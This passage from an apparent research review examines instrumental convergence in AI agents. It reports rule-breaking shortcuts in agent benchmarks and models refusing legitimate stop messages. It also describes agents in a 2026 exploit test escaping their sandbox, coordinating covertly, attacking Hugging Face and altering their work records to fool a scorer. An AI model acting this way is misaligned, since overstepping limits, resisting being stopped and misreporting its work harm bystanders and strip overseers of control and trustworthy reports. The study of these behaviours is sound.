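The rise is less certain than the fall. When a different model judged the same answers, it agreed with the first judge on only 55% of those from step 200, compared with 88% of those from the final model. The average score fell less sharply, from 0.303 after imitation to 0.224 at the end. Preliminary results for a larger model also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

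These findings count against the idea that more training for results always produces more instrumental behaviour. They don't show what would happen if the training rewarded gaining power. A model can't solve an equation by gaining power, so training of this kind may just have taught it to work on the problem it is given.

### What makes agents break rules

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid leading prompts and to include the comparisons that earlier tests lacked. They gave ten models seven realistic computing jobs, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times. Each job had an official route and a shortcut, which broke the rules in most versions. In one job, a team's cloud budget was running out. The model could cut back the service or request more money, or it could take credits from another team without the required approval. A program checked the final state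 of the system, so the main results didn't depend on interpreting what the models wrote.

The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Comparing the versions shows what made shortcuts more or less common:

| Change to the job | Effect on the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official route | +15.7 |
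| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Calling success critical | 0.0 |
| Adding a threat to survival to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The last row supports the idea that models take shortcuts partly because the shortcuts are useful. Raising the stakes had no effect, which is more surprising. An agent that weighed its job against the rules should break more rules as the job becomes more important. Higher stakes wouldn't change the plans of an agent that cared only about its job, because they multiply the value of success under every plan.

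Most runs contained no shortcut, even when the official route was blocked. In the budget job, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Either adding a reminder of the rules or giving the models an approved way to report the obstacle reduced that number to four.

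*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found similarly low rates of power-seeking when seven models worked as system administrators. Each run consisted of ten jobs in a row, for 2,800 jobs in total. Corrected for the judge's mistakes, the rates ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started jobs that nobody had assigned to it, apparently through confusion. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, the researchers also told a model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

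The rate also rose with difficulty, from 1.0% for jobs that took a model five or fewer turns to 8.7% for jobs that took 16 to 20. Threatening to terminate the models if they passed too few tests didn't increase the overall rate, but it did lead Claude Opus 4.6 to go back and repair its earlier failures, with survival as its stated reason. An agent can therefore treat survival as an instrumental goal and pursue it by doing its work better, which fits Thorstad's distinction between pursuing a useful thing and pursuing it catastrophically.

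Some models also resisted oversight. When a message that the researchers considered legitimate told them to abandon a job, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. The stated reason in both cases was doubt that the message was genuine. This is different from refusing to protect a goal, but it causes the same problem for someone who needs to stop the system.

Azarm and colleagues warn that the tasks in their benchmark may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear. Both benchmarks tested agents working alone, whereas the most serious incident of 2026 involved hundreds of agents working together.

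### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can break into software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to get into a target program, then retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped their test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

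Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nearly all ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

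Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are unintentionally impossible in this way. Within hours, the agents could produce the right flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

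Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier described it as a search for the answers, but many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags. Like Bostrom's AI with 32 paperclips, they went to great lengths to remove a doubt about their success, though their doubt was much larger and was mistaken. Their goal was bounded, since none of them could earn more than a pass.

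Hugging Face seemed to have something useful to the agents and wasn't in their way, so this case is more like taking resources from a bystander than removing an obstacle. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong pointed out an agent that called the activity malicious and declined to take part.

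Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the usual account of instrumental convergence. Several ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. The agents also said they wanted to help their peers, and one researcher told the investigators that the models had learned to collaborate during some of their training. So the agents' harmful choices can't all have come from each one calculating how to raise its own score.

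At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their work. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is some evidence about motive, but altered records could still mislead people, who rely on them to find out what an agent has done.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation. It also describes earlier problems. In May, an agent in training tried to get around the restrictions on its internet access because it had to complete a spreadsheet using files it had no permitted way to open. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The later incident was the worst case in a pattern that had lasted two months.

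The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The researchers weren't asked to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and says it may be the last.

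### Sixteen hours and a hundred thousand years

These agents worked on their tasks for a few days at most. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and describes measurements beyond that as unreliable. In the monument example, an AI with a 10% chance of failure had to look about 105,000 years ahead before removing people became the better plan, which is nearly 60 million times as long as 16 hours.

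But METR's figure measures ability, while the threshold is about how far into the future outcomes count for an agent. In principle, either could be long while the other is short. A model that could do only an hour's work, for example, might care about the next million years.

As in the monument example, attacking people serves an agent's goal only when leaving them alone is riskier than the attack. That is rare in ordinary office work, especially for an agent whose attack would probably fail. But when a task is impossible within the rules, an agent that follows them is certain to fail, so an agent that cares only about passing would prefer any other method that might succeed. A blocked task therefore immediately creates an incentive that required a very long future in the monument example. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route increased rule-breaking more than any other change.

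Current agents can therefore be dangerous without having a goal for the distant future. But an agent whose task is blocked has a reason to get around whatever is blocking it, while the AI with the monument had a reason to act against everyone who might ever interfere.

### Goals beyond the task

No study appears to show a current model pursuing a final goal about the far future, or to test whether a model would sacrifice its present task for an outcome centuries away. In the closest work, researchers ask models for their opinions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) includes questions about the ethics of the distant future, such as how to act when the stakes are enormous but the probabilities are unknown, and sorts the answers into future-focused and present-focused positions.

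*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tests something closer to cosmic preferences. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, an idea closely related to acausal trade. The experiment gives models 30 imagined futures based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, the model has to choose whether to put human welfare first, reduce suffering or follow "cosmic norms", whatever those might be. Its choices show which option it prefers when asked, but not that it would work towards any of these futures unprompted.

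Researchers know more about how models choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of up to about $85. A model that discounted the future at a steady rate would be more willing to wait when the later sum was larger and less willing when the delay was longer. Most of the models didn't follow this pattern, so no single discount factor describes them well.

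The wording of the question also matters. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged thinking about the future. The models that handled these prompts correctly also tended to choose later rewards when deciding for themselves as AIs. This is some evidence of patience, but only in questionnaire choices about money.

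Models seem to have some stable preferences that nobody gave them on purpose. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that their choices reveal coherent value systems. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, rather than only asking what they preferred. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and they preferred tasks similar to what they write when free to choose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

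The trend towards coherence is what Omohundro expected of more advanced systems. But the preferences are about which task to do next, and a system can have them without having a goal for the far future.

A model's goal for a task also seems to depend heavily on the text it is given. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and process each token through a fixed number of layers. Passing information from one token to the next uses up a layer. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model with 30 layers could therefore pass a goal forward for at most 30 tokens, yet models routinely keep to a goal for longer. They do this at least partly by rereading the goal in the task's instructions.

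A goal kept in this way could outlast any single run of a model if the text survived and other agents read it. This happened on a small scale in July. The agent that started the main message board passed its research on cheating to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The messages remained, but activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day.
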